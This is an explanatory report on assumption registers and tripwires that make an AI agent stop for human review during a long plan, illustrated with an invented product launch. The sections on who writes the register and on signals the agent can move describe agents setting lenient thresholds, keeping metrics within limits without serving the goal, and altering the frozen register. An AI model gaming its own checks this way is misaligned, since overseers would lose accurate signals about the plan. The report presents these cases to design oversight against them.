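# Pre-registered assumptions and tripwires for human review of plans run by AI agents

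## What the practice is and where it comes from

An AI agent is a system that makes a plan and uses tools to carry it out over many steps, with limited supervision. A plan is a sequence of actions that should reach a goal if the planner's assumptions about the world are roughly right. On a job that lasts several weeks, those assumptions can fail. If a forecast turns out wrong, for example, the agent still has its task list and working tools, so it can continue with the plan.

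Pre-registered assumptions and tripwires are one way for a person to notice, in time to act, that a plan's assumptions no longer hold. Before the agent starts, someone writes down what the plan assumes about the world. For each assumption, they choose a measurement that would show whether it still holds and set the limit at which the agent must stop. If a measurement crosses its limit, a person re-examines the whole plan, including the reasons for having it.

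### A twelve-week launch

This report uses one invented example throughout to explain the terms. A wholesaler has an agent run a twelve-week product launch, including ordering the stock and setting the prices. The wholesaler expects to sell 1,000 units a week, with a standard deviation of 100. If sales follow a bell curve, they will be between 900 and 1,100 units in about two weeks out of three. The launch loses money if the true weekly mean, the average over many weeks, is below 900. The wholesaler can cancel the supply contract free of charge until the end of week 6, with one week's notice. A review of the plan takes up to a week.

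So notice has to reach the supplier by the end of week 5, and a review that takes the full week has to begin by the end of week 4. Sales figures from week 8 would give a much better estimate of demand, but by then it is too late to withdraw for free. Acting on the first bad week would be too hasty, because the loss-making level is only one standard deviation below the forecast, and a healthy launch will still sell fewer than 900 units in about one week out of six.

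The overseer is the person responsible for the agent's plan, who can continue, change or end it. An assumption is a statement about the present or future world that the plan relies on, such as "demand averages about 1,000 units a week." This assumption is load-bearing because its failure would require a significant change to the plan, and vulnerable because a plausible event, such as a competitor's price cut, could break it before week 12. Tripwires are for assumptions with both properties, and many of the plan's assumptions lack one. The launch would fail without working roads, but that assumption isn't vulnerable because the roads will very likely still be there in twelve weeks. The usual courier may well drop out, but that assumption isn't load-bearing because the agent can book another courier.

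### The cycle, once through

The work starts with an assumption register: a dated list of assumptions, signals, thresholds and responses, which nobody changes once the agent is running. A signal is the quantity or event that one observes in order to tell whether an assumption still holds, here the number of units sold each week. A tripwire is a signal with a threshold and a response fixed in advance, and the response is always a stop and a human review. In the launch register the line might say that if average weekly sales fall below a certain figure, the agent places no further orders and changes no prices until the overseer has decided what to do. (Choosing that figure takes some arithmetic.)

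Suppose the agent then runs the plan, and sales in the first four weeks are 870, 830, 880 and 820 units, an average of 850. The tripwire fires, the agent stops, and the overseer has to find out what the low figure means.

Demand may be weak, or it may be fine and customers could not order the product because, for example, a fault in the warehouse system showed it as out of stock for half of every week. If demand is fine, the tripwire has given a false alarm, meaning that it fired although the assumption still held. The opposite error is a miss, in which an assumption fails and its tripwire does not fire in time. Whether a tripwire fires early enough depends on its warning time, which is the time between when it fires and the last moment at which the plan can still be changed cheaply. A tripwire that fires at the end of week 4 leaves one week of warning time, and the review may use up all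 of it.

After the review, the overseer can resume the plan, revise it (with smaller orders or a different price, for example), or end it and cancel the contract. Resuming the plan unchanged after a tripwire has fired is called an override. An override can be the right decision, as when the overseer finds the warehouse fault, has it repaired and restarts the launch. A revised plan rests on its own assumptions, so it needs a revised register, and the process repeats.

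### What other kinds of approval leave out

A more familiar way to supervise an agent is to have a person approve its actions one by one. In week 5 of the launch, the approver would see an order for 1,000 units at the contract price, from the usual supplier and within the budget. Like the week 4 order, it matches the plan and is correct for a product that sells 1,000 units a week. But the reason for the plan no longer holds, and the approval procedure does not require anyone to check it, though a careful approver might raise it unprompted.

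Reviewing the plan once, at the start, lets a person see the reasons for it. But in week 0 the only evidence about demand is a forecast, and the figures that could confirm or refute it do not exist yet. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) describe a method they developed for the United States Army. Under such uncertainty, they recommend doing what needs to be done now and watching for the changes that will resolve the uncertainty later.

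The older checks are still needed. If the agent orders 100,000 units by mistake while demand matches the forecast, no assumption about demand has failed, so only a check on the order itself will help. Tripwires also can't fire for assumptions missing from the register, which is a good reason to read the plan closely before it starts.

### Why the threshold comes before the results

The main argument against simply checking the sales figures every Monday, without thresholds, is escalation of commitment, which means persisting with a failing course of action because one has invested in it. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) introduced the idea with a role-played investment decision. Staw's later review, *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (1981), explained that someone who has suffered a setback can often recoup the loss by committing more, so each setback becomes a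 reason for further commitment. By week 4, the overseer of the launch has paid for stock and perhaps promised results to a superior. A bigger discount and one more large order might save the launch or double the loss, and the overseer has to judge this after having chosen the launch.

The tendency is well known, but its strength is less certain. FORRT's replication record, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists two later attempts to replicate Staw's experiment. One failed and the other had mixed results. It is also unclear how far AI systems share the tendency. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, found that one language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, mostly moved money away from failing divisions when it decided alone, but escalated in 99.2 percent of trials when two instances decided together as peers.

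Another reason to decide beforehand, besides escalation, is that people misjudge what they expected. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) describes hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after it has happened than before. A vague prediction makes this worse because almost any result can fit it. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher predicts only that a treatment will improve health, measures five health outcomes, and afterwards treats the only one that improved as the one that mattered. "The launch should do well" is similarly vague. With sales at 850, the overseer can point to growing repeat orders or a public holiday in week 2, and may sincerely believe that they had expected a slow start all along. A stated minimum for average sales leaves much less room for this.

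Even if people had no biases, someone would still have to choose the threshold in advance. Software that may have to stop the agent at three in the morning needs a number to compare the sales figures with.

### Where the parts come from

The vocabulary of assumptions owes most to RAND, an American research institute. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, its analysts were helping the Army with Army 21, a planning exercise that looked up to 30 years ahead. Planners usually extrapolated trends to a likely future world and planned for that, but as the Cold War ended, no single future looked likely enough to plan around. Dewar and colleagues instead started with the assumptions already built into the existing plan. Their "important" assumptions are what this report calls load-bearing, and their definition of vulnerability is practically the same as the one used here. For each vulnerable assumption,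 they look for signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate that its vulnerability is changing.

The main difference between a signpost and a tripwire is that a signpost does not trigger a stop. A signpost also often needs interpreting. For example, the Army assumed that it would keep a primary role in maintaining global stability, and United Nations intervention in conflicts in its place was a possible sign that the assumption was failing. Dewar and colleagues concluded that no single intervention would be conclusive, and that planners would have to judge which set of interventions was enough. Weekly sales are easier to interpret, but some assumptions behind a launch can't be checked against a weekly figure.

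The 1993 report acknowledges that nothing done in the short term could prove the method works. The test it offers is whether planners find the method useful, which is thin evidence. The diagnosis behind the method is perhaps more persuasive than the evidence that it works. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), a later book on the method, traces many unwelcome surprises to assumptions that an organization's leaders had not expected to fail or had forgotten they were making.

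Fixing a document before the results come in is well known in science as preregistration. Researchers preregister a study by committing to the steps of the analysis before they know the outcome, usually by posting the plan to an independent registry that preserves it. They can still depart from the plan. If fewer volunteers turn up than expected, for example, they report the change and the reason for it, and readers can judge how much it matters. The Center for Open Science's *Preregistration plan not prison* makes the same point in its title. An assumption register similarly allows overrides.

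Even here the evidence is incomplete. Nosek and colleagues call the theoretical case for preregistration strong but the empirical support correlational, and in 2017 they saw too little experimental evidence to say that preregistered analyses are more reproducible. They also cite a sample of preregistered studies in which 40 percent of the published papers left out at least one experimental condition. Registration made it possible to find these omissions but did not prevent them, and detection may also be the more realistic thing to expect from a register for an agent.

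The practice of stopping when a preset condition is met comes from clinical trials. Peter Armitage, a British statistician, worked on munitions inspection during the Second World War. Testers would take a small sample of fuses from a batch, pass or fail the batch if the result was clear, and draw more fuses if it was not. Armitage (2013) recalls in *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting* that he later applied the idea to medicine, where the reason for stopping early was ethical rather than economic, since a trial should not keep giving patients a treatment that is plainly worse. But a trial that stops too early leaves an inconclusive result, and it may then be hard to justify another trial of the same question.

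Looking at the data often creates a further problem, because each look is another chance to be misled by luck. Gluud and Thorlund (2025) give the standard example in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. If a test has a 5 percent chance of finding a difference between two equally good treatments, applying it ten times as the data come in raises the chance of at least one such finding to nearly 20 percent. McPherson's remedy was to fix the number and timing of the looks in the protocol and use a stricter significance threshold at each, in this example 1.07 percent instead of 5. Statisticians have since worked out several such stopping boundaries. One of them, described in the textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* for a trial with five looks, requires significance at the 0.1 percent level at each of the first four looks and at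 the ordinary 5 percent level only at the last. The wholesaler who checks sales every Monday has the same problem on a smaller scale.

In large trials, a committee reviews the data as they accumulate, a practice that became common in the 1970s. Armitage served on many of these committees and lost interest in strict stopping rules, because the timing of interim reviews was hard to predict and evidence from outside the trial could matter as much as the data inside it. By the early 1990s he regarded the theoretical boundaries as general guidance rather than binding rules. He had done much to introduce those boundaries, so his change of view is a serious point in favor of leaving the overseer some discretion.

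The remaining source of the practice is work on a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, a wheeled machine that moved between rooms and pushed boxes around 1970. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes PLANEX1, the program that supervised the robot. Before each action, PLANEX1 checked whether the conditions that the rest of the plan needed were still true. In the paper's example, the plan takes the robot through a door that its model of the building wrongly lists as open. When the robot finds the door closed, no remaining part of the plan can work, so the system makes a new plan that goes through two other doors.

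PLANEX1 handled a failed assumption without calling anyone, which is sensible when the assumption is about a door. Its conditions covered whether the plan could still bring the boxes together, but not whether anyone still wanted them together. A launch that sells 850 units a week would always pass that kind of check, because the supplier still delivers and the agent can still place its orders. But the commercial case for the launch has failed, and in the practice described here, that failure goes to the overseer.

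## Writing down the assumptions before the agent starts

Planners often overlook their own assumptions. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in the Army's draft doctrine of September 1990. The drafters had stated 15 of them and left eight implicit. The analysts printed nine as examples and, in retrospect, thought that only the implicit ones among those nine were arguably important. The sample is small, and the analysts were judging assumptions they had identified themselves, but the result isn't surprising, because people who write an assumption down have usually already thought about it.

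The analysts' definition of an assumption also doesn't depend on whether it is true. They count the claim that the Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks as an assumption, even though it sounds like a fact, because someone arrived at the figure by indirect measurement. The wholesaler's right to cancel free of charge also sounds like a fact, but the plan still relies on somebody having read the clause correctly and on nobody agreeing to different terms in week 2.

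### Finding the assumptions

The quickest way to find the assumptions is to mark every statement about the future in the plan that has no "if" or "probably" in it. For example, the agent's plan might say "order 1,000 units every Monday, to arrive two weeks later." That depends on customers buying about 1,000 units a week and the supplier delivering within 14 days, but neither condition is written down.

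Dewar and colleagues suggest finding a plan's assumptions by looking for statements that reflect a choice, such as an army's decision to stress offensive operations, and asking what would have to be true of the world for that choice to be the right one. A promise to produce the best soldiers is less useful because no army would choose to produce the worst. In the launch plan, ordering every week rather than once a month is a choice that makes sense only if deliveries are quick. An instruction to answer customers politely reveals no such assumption.

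A slower method is to take the steps one at a time and ask what each needs. In *The Joker Is Wild*, Marshall (2011), a retired brigadier general, works through a plan to evacuate American citizens from a foreign country by way of collection points. He points out that the plan relies on people being able to reach those points, and that if they can't, someone has to decide whether soldiers go and fetch them. The plan also relies on having a safe haven and enough ships or aircraft to get the evacuees there. Ready-made lists of such questions exist for commercial plans. McGrath (2008), in *Building a Discovery Driven Plan*, starts with what exactly the business sells and how its costs, assets and revenue will work. A standard list is good at catching common omissions, but it can't include assumptions specific to one plan.

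The planner can also imagine that the plan has failed and ask why, an exercise often called a premortem. Dewar and colleagues use a similar exercise to prepare for failures. They pick one assumption that could plausibly fail, treat its failure as certain, and replan from there. To find new assumptions, the planner leaves the cause of failure open. For example, the planner might suppose that the launch has lost money by the end of week 12 and ask what happened. Someone may answer that a competitor cut its price in week 2, or that the stock sat in customs for a month, and each answer points to something that the plan took for granted.

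These methods work better if the agent and a person each use them separately and then compare lists. An agent can produce forty plausible assumptions in a minute, and a person who reads them first will probably start correcting the list instead of thinking about the plan. The entries that appear on only one list deserve the most discussion. For example, the agent might list a payment service that it calls several hundred times a day but the person has never heard of. The person might list the sales director's support for the product, which isn't mentioned in any document the agent has read.

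A third reader can then look at the combined list. In his later book on the method, Dewar advises telling such a reader that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, since a newcomer may then add something that seems too obvious to mention. The reader should have the finished plan as well as the overseer's original instructions, because planning creates its own assumptions. The book describes a company whose rival is about to make the same product more cheaply. The company decides to rebuild its factory in a novel way, and the cost leaves it dependent on stable interest rates for three years, which nobody would have thought of by analyzing the rival.

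Dewar reports that a typical application of the method turns up at least one or two implicit assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. He is a developer of the method, and his report has no comparison group. One of his cases also shows that finding an assumption may be of little use by itself. In late 2000, analysts told a manufacturing company's head of planning that its plans seemed to rely on continued economic growth. He was taken aback but agreed that the company should think about a downturn. The market fell before the company had got very far.

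### Deciding which assumptions need a tripwire

The first step of the RAND method ends by testing whether each assumption is important, meaning that the plan would have to change significantly if the assumption were false. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces. Dewar and colleagues negated this assumption and found that the Army would operate in much the same way, so it was not important by this test, even though the Army had spent a lot of money preparing for joint campaigns. The Army also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective. That assumption was important, because the doctrine would have had serious problems if it were false.

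Negating an assumption is also a good way to work out how to word it. The wholesaler's plan has to change if mean demand is below 900 units a week, because the launch then loses money. The demand assumption should therefore be written as "at least 900 units a week." The forecast, "about 1,000 units a week," is a worse wording because a mean of 950 arguably breaks it, even though the wholesaler would carry on as before.

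The second step asks whether a plausible event could break the assumption in time to matter. This requires a planning horizon, the furthest date that the plan considers, since any assumption could fail over an unlimited period. Dewar and colleagues then collect "elements of change", which are events or conditions that differ from today, could plausibly occur before the horizon, and have some bearing on the organization. They stress that the question is what could happen, and that analysts tend to predict what will happen instead. Analysts can also easily misjudge whether an event bears on the organization. By their account, Swiss watchmakers produced the first digital watch and dismissed it as a curiosity with no real connection to their trade.

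The analysts collected these events for the Army with a version of the Delphi method, which RAND had devised to gather a group's opinions without letting one member dominate. They asked 16 colleagues, almost half of them serving officers, to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years, which was meant to stop them from extrapolating from the news. Before guessing what the Army's role had become, each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. The participants wrote their first questions alone, saw everyone else's, and wrote a new set. They then ranked their questions and explained how each related to the Army's way of operating. Fourteen finished the exercise.

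The exercise can easily be scaled down to a twelve-week launch. Someone who has been away for those weeks might ask whether a competitor cut its price, whether the supplier was still in business, or whether a safety regulator had objected to the product. People from outside the wholesaler may be better at thinking of such questions than its own staff. Dewar and colleagues thought that knowledge of the organization was crucial for finding its assumptions, but that it was almost better to have outsiders name the events that could break them. Matching the events to the assumptions is the weakest part of the procedure. The analysts did it by discussion and acknowledged that they had no systematic method.

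### Why the list should stay long

An assumption can usually break in several ways, and the most likely one may not be the one that happens. The Army once assumed that it would keep large forces stationed in Europe. Dewar and colleagues list the ways this could have ended. The Europeans could have asked the troops to leave, American public opinion could have forced the president to withdraw them, an enemy could have overrun Europe, or the United States could have disbanded its army. The threat could also have disappeared, which is what happened when the Soviet empire collapsed. The analysts say nobody would have picked this beforehand as the most plausible break. A planner who had recorded only the most likely break would still have listed the right assumption, but might have spent the 1980s monitoring the wrong signs, such as opinion polls about troop withdrawals.

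They therefore warn against shortening the list early. They consider two thousand assumptions clearly too many, but they advise planners to wait at least until the second step, which removes the assumptions that nothing plausible could break. If the list is still too long, they would cut the assumptions with the lowest risk, which is roughly an assumption's importance multiplied by the probability that it fails before the horizon. They would make even these cuts reluctantly and with the organization's leaders involved, because every deletion takes away an option that the leaders might have wanted.

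Ranking failures by cost times probability is close to guessing when the failures are rare and expensive, because few people can tell a 1 percent chance from a 2 percent chance by judgment. Suppose the supplier's bankruptcy would cost the wholesaler $200,000 and has a 2 percent chance of happening, while a late delivery would cost $10,000 and has a 30 percent chance. The expected costs are $4,000 and $3,000, so the bankruptcy ranks higher. If its chance is really 1 percent, its expected cost falls to $2,000 and the late delivery ranks higher.

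An agent also has less reason to shorten the list. The RAND analysts developed only four assumptions into complete fictional worlds, one for each assumption, whereas software can compare fifty figures with fifty limits with very little computation. The overseer's time is still scarce, and each additional tripwire can produce false alarms. But an assumption can stay in the register marked "no tripwire," where a person who later re-examines the plan will see it.

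### How soldiers and entrepreneurs keep track of assumptions

In American joint doctrine, which guides how the armed services plan operations together, an assumption stands in for a missing fact. According to the planning manual of the time, which Marshall quotes, planners need assumptions to continue planning, and the staff should try to resolve all of them before issuing the order. Subordinate commanders treat a higher headquarters' assumptions as true unless they are disproved, but should challenge unrealistic ones.

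Marshall worried that staff would read this as a matter for the planning stage and stop managing assumptions once the operation began, even though the manual calls for continual review. His stronger complaint was that no joint publication gave a method for judging whether an assumption was valid or how critical it was. He proposed a matrix that ties each assumption to a decision and to the information needed for it. The staff rate the assumption's probability, the damage if it fails, how sensitive it is to small changes in conditions, how soon it matters, and how much of the missing information has come in. They can also rate any of these as "uncertain," which is sensible because planners would otherwise have to invent an answer.

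The matrix is a close model for an assumption register, but Marshall meant it to give commanders the confidence to act on intuition when information is incomplete. The staff use his ratings to decide what to work on next, not whether to stop the operation. The doctrine's goal of resolving assumptions before the order goes out is also of limited use for the launch, because the sales figures only come in later.

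Discovery-driven planning, a 1995 method for planning new business ventures, deals with this by organizing the work around the assumptions. *Putting Discovery-Driven Planning to Work*, a 2008 teaching case by Cooper, McGrath and MacMillan, lists the steps in order: define the main uncertainties, rank them, and then build a plan of milestones on them. McGrath describes a checkpoint as a moment when the planners will learn something. If the venture assumes that at least 10 percent of visitors to a website will click through, the checkpoint is to put up a website and count how many do. The venture receives each portion of its money only after passing a milestone.

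A venture at a checkpoint needs good enough evidence to continue, whereas an agent with tripwires continues by default and stops only if the evidence is bad enough. If no evidence arrives, the venture waits and the agent keeps ordering stock. A checkpoint is therefore safer for a large step that nobody can undo. The wholesaler could apply this idea before the agent starts by offering the product in one city for a fortnight, to learn something about demand while the commitment is still small. For steps that recur every week, though, a human would have to approve each one, and the overseer would gain little from using an agent.

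McGrath also recommends writing assumptions down because people forget what they assumed when they made a decision, or come to treat it as a fact and look for information that supports it. She suggests keeping a written list and going back to it periodically. In *Actively Managing and Redirecting Projects*, a chapter of the 2009 book on the method, *Discovery-Driven Growth*, planners use a checklist of assumptions and a chart of checkpoints. The chapter attributes the method's power to how a team uses these documents to learn, so a register that nobody reads after week 0 would be useless.

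### What an entry contains

An entry begins with the assumption and the reason for believing it, so that a reviewer can judge how much to trust it. The 14-day delivery time deserves more trust if it comes from the supplier's record over the past year than if it comes from a salesperson's promise. The entry then lists the steps that depend on the assumption, so that the overseer can see which parts of the plan are in doubt if it fails.

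The next fields are the signal, the threshold and the data source, which is the specific system or document the signal comes from. Two departments may count "units sold" differently, for instance before and after returns, and this should be discovered before the agent starts. The entry also names an owner, who makes sure the data keep arriving and can explain an odd figure. The owner need not be the overseer. The last two fields are the response and an expiry date, after which the assumption no longer matters or someone must check it again.

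Most first drafts are too vague for these fields. If the assumption is "the supplier is reliable," for example, reviewers can't tell whether a delivery three days late or a shipment with a few damaged boxes contradicts it. Someone has to decide what the supplier must be reliable at before anyone can know what to measure. A testable version would be "every order reaches the warehouse within 14 days of the agent placing it, from week 1 to week 12." Two people who disagree about the supplier could check this against the order dates and warehouse receipts and get the same answer.

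A careless rewrite can lose part of what the original meant. The new statement covers only delivery times, so if damaged goods would also change the plan, they need their own entry. The vague sentence left that question open, and it is better to settle it before the launch.

### Who writes it

The overseer should sign the register and write at least part of it. An agent that writes it alone will probably leave out any guess it mistook for a fact while planning. It may also adopt assumptions from its instructions. If the overseer's brief gives demand as 1,000 units a week, the agent has little reason to question the figure, much like a subordinate commander who receives an assumption from headquarters.

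An agent also has an incentive to fill the register with lenient thresholds if its developers trained it to complete tasks or the wholesaler judges it by completed launches. It doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone, and people who set their own targets face the same temptation.

The overseer would also lose the practice of thinking the plan through. Arguing in week 0 about whether 900 is the right figure prepares the overseer to understand what a tripwire means when it fires in week 4. An overseer who had approved forty entries with one click would have to start from the beginning at that point, with at most a week for the review.

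But a person working alone would do worse on the details, because the plan may have several hundred steps and the agent can go through all of them and list what each one needs. Dewar and colleagues have planners identify everything that could threaten the plan and leaders decide what to do about it, and a similar division is reasonable here. The agent and a person draft separately, and the overseer decides what goes in, sets or approves every threshold, and takes responsibility for any deletion.

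### Freezing the register

A list of assumptions is pre-registered when people can later prove what it said before the results came in. The register therefore needs a timestamp from before the agent's first action, preferably one that project staff can't alter. A simple way to get one is to send a copy to someone outside the project. For a longer or confidential register, the overseer can send only a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from the file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different string, so anyone who holds the original hash can check that the register hasn't changed. The natural time to do this is when management approves the plan. Even where planning never really ends, as Dewar's book notes, planners usually stop changing the plan for long enough to have it approved.

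The agent should be able to read the frozen version but not edit it, and the system that stores the file has to enforce this. An instruction to the agent is weaker protection, because the agent may misread it or lose track of it by week 9. An honest attempt to update an outdated figure would do as much damage as a dishonest one.

Some entries will still need to change. The supplier may move to another warehouse, or someone may think of an assumption that everybody missed. As in scientific preregistration, these changes should be visible. An amendment leaves the old entry in place and adds a new one with the date, the reason, who asked for it, the overseer's approval, and the data that had come in by then. The agent can propose an amendment but can't approve one.

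Suppose that after three weeks of 870, 830 and 880 units, the sales manager asks to lower the figure in the demand entry from 900 to 850 because week 2 had a public holiday. The log would show the request next to the three low figures that everyone had already seen. It is harder to say whether the overseer should ever loosen an entry in this situation, but at least nobody could claim in week 12 that the figure had always been 850.

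### The register for the launch

The wholesaler's register has four entries with tripwires.

| Field | Demand | Delivery | Unit cost | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Mean weekly sales are at least 900 units | Every order arrives within 14 days | Each unit costs at most $40 | The wholesaler can cancel free of charge until the end of week 6 |
| Reason | Forecast of 1,000 units a week | Supplier's record over the past year | Supplier's written quote | Signed contract |
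| Steps that depend on it | Weekly orders, prices | Timing of every order | Prices, size of orders | Buying stock before demand is known |
| Signal | Units sold each week | Age of the oldest order still on its way | Cost per unit on each invoice | Any message or document that affects the contract terms |
| Threshold | Open | More than 14 days | More than $40 | Any change to the cancellation clause, or a dispute about it |
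| Data source | Sales system | Order log and warehouse receipts | Supplier's invoices | Contract file and supplier's messages |
| Owner | Sales manager | Warehouse manager | Purchasing manager | Company lawyer |
| Response | Stop and review | Stop and review | Stop and review | Stop and review |
| Expiry date | End of week 12 | End of week 12 | End of week 12 | End of week 5 |

The cancellation entry expires a week before the right to cancel does, because the supplier needs a week's notice. The entry is useful even though the wholesaler has a signed contract, because the agent deals with the supplier every week and could plausibly accept a discount in return for a shorter cancellation period. The unit cost would go down and the other three entries would show no problem, but the wholesaler would have lost the right to cancel for free without anyone deciding to give it up.

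The entries also depend on one another, because the break-even figure of 900 changes with the unit cost. For example, if the selling price were $60 and fixed costs were $18,000 a week, a unit cost of $40 would leave a margin of $20, and the launch would break even at 900 sales a week. At a unit cost of $42, the margin would be $18 and the launch would need 1,000 sales a week to break even, which is the entire forecast. A reviewer checking the register because of a $42 invoice should therefore look at the demand entry too, even if its own tripwire has not fired.

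The wholesaler still has to set the demand threshold before the agent starts. The 900 in the statement refers to the true weekly mean, which a few weeks of sales can only roughly estimate, so 900 may be a poor threshold even though it is the obvious choice.

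## Choosing what to measure and where to set the threshold

Before setting the demand threshold, the wholesaler should check that weekly sales are worth measuring, because an exact limit on a misleading figure would only give false confidence.

### What makes a signal clear

Dewar and colleagues say that a signpost, the RAND method's warning sign for an assumption, must at least be unambiguous and genuine. People who see it should agree on what it means, and nobody should have produced it to mislead them.

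No one would stage a United Nations peacekeeping mission to fool the American army, but a real mission is still an ambiguous sign that the Army is losing its global role. Dewar and colleagues thought the evidence would be unclear even if the United Nations stepped into all of the next seven conflicts. They counted its deployment of troops to Croatia as a further sign, but a doubtful one, because the conflict was within a single nation.

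Their example of a usable signpost comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the Troll field. The case for the platform assumed that the price of gas would stay where it had been for nearly ten years. European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet Union to 35 percent of their gas and oil markets. If relations improved, they might drop the limit and let in cheap Soviet gas.

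Shell's planners couldn't measure "relations," but they could work out what an opening would require, including people to lead it. They listed politicians and economists who might do so, among them Mikhail Gorbachev and Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985, Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser. An appointment like this is unambiguous, and no government would make one to mislead Shell. It also came early, since Dewar and colleagues, writing about it eight years later, still described the 35 percent limit as about to fall. But the story is a selected success. Dewar and colleagues took it from a book by Peter Schwartz, and they don't mention how many other appointments would have looked just as significant.

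The clearest signs often come too late. The most convincing sign against the assumption that American long-range weapons will stay effective would be a war in which they fail. A rival's demonstration of a countermeasure is less conclusive but much more useful, because the time from a demonstration to a working system is fairly well known, which gives planners a rough idea of when the countermeasure will be ready. In another of the report's examples, a publisher wants to know whether more people are reading books. One of its signposts is new bookstores that survive for three years, which takes too long to observe to guide a twelve-week plan.

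Weekly sales figures are a reasonable compromise for the launch. They arrive every Monday and are fairly hard to misread, although a stock fault can make healthy demand look weak. Visits to the product page would show a change sooner, but many visitors never buy anything. The wholesaler can watch both. Dewar and colleagues expect most assumptions to need several signposts and allow for a signpost that people start watching only after another has been triggered.

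### Signals that the agent can move

The RAND analysts worried about deception by outsiders, such as an enemy sending false messages or a buyer who insists that an offer is final. An agent adds another difficulty, because its ordinary work changes the figures the overseer is watching.

In the previous section, the product sells for $60, costs $40, and has to cover fixed costs of $18,000 a week. Suppose a competitor's offer reduces demand at that price to 850 units a week, so that the launch loses $1,000 a week. The agent cuts the price to $55, and sales go back up to 1,000. Sales now match the forecast, but the margin is only $15 a unit and the launch loses $3,000 a week. It would have to sell 1,200 units a week to break even.

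Cutting the price when sales slow is normal, and the wholesaler gave the agent authority over prices, so the cut need not have been dishonest. But the demand assumption was about sales at the planned price, which sales after the cut don't measure.

The wholesaler therefore needs a margin entry in the register too. Its signal is the total margin, the number of units sold multiplied by the difference between price and unit cost. At the planned price and cost, a minimum of $18,000 a week equals 900 units. A discount passes only if it brings in enough extra customers to make up for the lower price. The sales signal is still worth keeping because a reviewer can compare the two. Steady sales with a falling margin suggest discounting or higher costs, whereas a fall in both suggests weak demand.

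Other signals in the register have similar loopholes. The delivery signal is the age of the oldest order still on its way. If the agent cancels an order after 13 days and places it again, the age goes back to zero and customers wait another two weeks. For unit cost, the supplier might offer a lower price per unit plus a separate handling fee, and the agent might sensibly accept. A good precaution is to ask, for each signal, how the agent could most easily keep it within its limit without helping the launch. If the agent could plausibly do that, the register needs either a second signal that the same action would make worse or a data source that the agent can't affect. Dewar and colleagues prefer signposts that are hard to misrepresent but admit that planners can't always find them.

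### How probable a failure has to be

A review costs money even if it finds nothing wrong. Suppose it takes $2,000 of staff time. If demand has failed and nobody finds out before the deadline, the wholesaler will pay $80,000 in cancellation fees and unsold stock that it could have avoided. Let p be the probability that the assumption has failed, C the cost of a review, and L the avoidable loss. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the wholesaler pays C and avoids the loss. A review is therefore worth its cost when

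p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / L.

With these figures the threshold is 2,000 / 80,000, or 2.5 percent. The overseer should hold a review even if the launch is 97 percent likely to be fine. At exactly 2.5 percent, one review in 40 would find a failure. The 40 reviews would cost $80,000, and catching that failure would save $80,000.

L includes only the money a review can still save, not money already spent. If the overseer would find the failure but carry on in one case out of four, a review of a failing plan saves $60,000 on average, and the threshold rises to 3.3 percent. The threshold also rises with time. By week 8 the cancellation fee is due whatever the review finds, and if only $20,000 is still avoidable, the threshold is 10 percent. If an $80,000 loss would bankrupt a wholesaler, however, it should review at a lower probability than the formula gives, because the formula doesn't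 account for the added harm of bankruptcy.

### Two rules for the same sales figures

The cost rule requires a probability, but the sales system only reports units sold. Any rule based on units will produce both false alarms and misses, and the trade-off between them is easiest to see by comparing two simple rules.

One rule is to stop if sales in any single week are below 850. That limit is 1.5 standard deviations below the forecast, so if sales follow a bell curve, 6.7 percent of healthy weeks will fall below it. Over twelve healthy weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.933¹², or 56 percent. If mean demand falls to 850, the rule has a 50 percent chance of catching the drop each week.

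The other rule is to average the sales over weeks 1 to 4, 5 to 8, and 9 to 12, and stop if any of these averages is below 900. Good and bad weeks partly cancel out in an average. If the weeks are independent, the standard deviation of an average over n weeks is 100 / √n, which is 50 for four weeks. The limit of 900 is therefore two standard deviations below the forecast, and if demand matches the forecast, each window has a 2.3 percent chance of a false alarm. Over all twelve weeks the chance is 6.7 percent, the same as the first rule's for a single week. If demand is 850 for a full window, the limit is one standard deviation above that level, and the rule catches the fall 84 percent of the time.

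An overseer who gets an alarm mainly wants to know how likely it is to be right, which also depends on how common failures are. Suppose that demand has fallen to 850 in 10 percent of four-week windows. Out of 1,000 windows, the four-week rule fires in 84 of the 100 with a fall and in about 20 of the 900 healthy ones, so about 80 percent of its alarms are right. Now suppose that demand has fallen by the same proportion in 10 percent of weeks. Out of 1,000 weeks, the weekly rule fires in 50 of the 100 bad ones and 60 of the 900 healthy ones, so only 45 percent of its alarms are right.

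| | One week below 850 | Four-week mean below 900 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per check | 6.7% of weeks | 2.3% of windows |
| At least one false alarm in a healthy twelve-week run | 56% | 6.7% |
| Chance of catching a fall to 850 | 50% each week | 84% per full window |
| Alarms that are right, if 10% of weeks or windows have a fall | 45% | 80% |

This comparison covers only one possible failure, a true mean of 850. A true mean of 880 also loses money, and the four-week rule would catch it in 66 percent of windows.

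### Why 900 is roughly the right figure

So far, 900 is in the four-week rule only because it is the break-even point, which is a poor reason. To use the cost rule instead, the wholesaler has to convert a four-week average into a probability of failure. If demand is either 1,000 or 850, a given average x is

exp(0.06 × (925 − x))

times as likely under weak demand as under healthy demand. Multiplying this ratio by the odds of weak demand before the launch gives the odds afterwards. If one window in ten has weak demand, the odds beforehand are 1 to 9, and the results are as follows.

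| Four-week average | Probability that demand has fallen to 850 |
|---|---|
| 950 | 2.4% |
| 925 | 10% |
| 900 | 33% |
| 875 | 69% |
| 850 | 91% |

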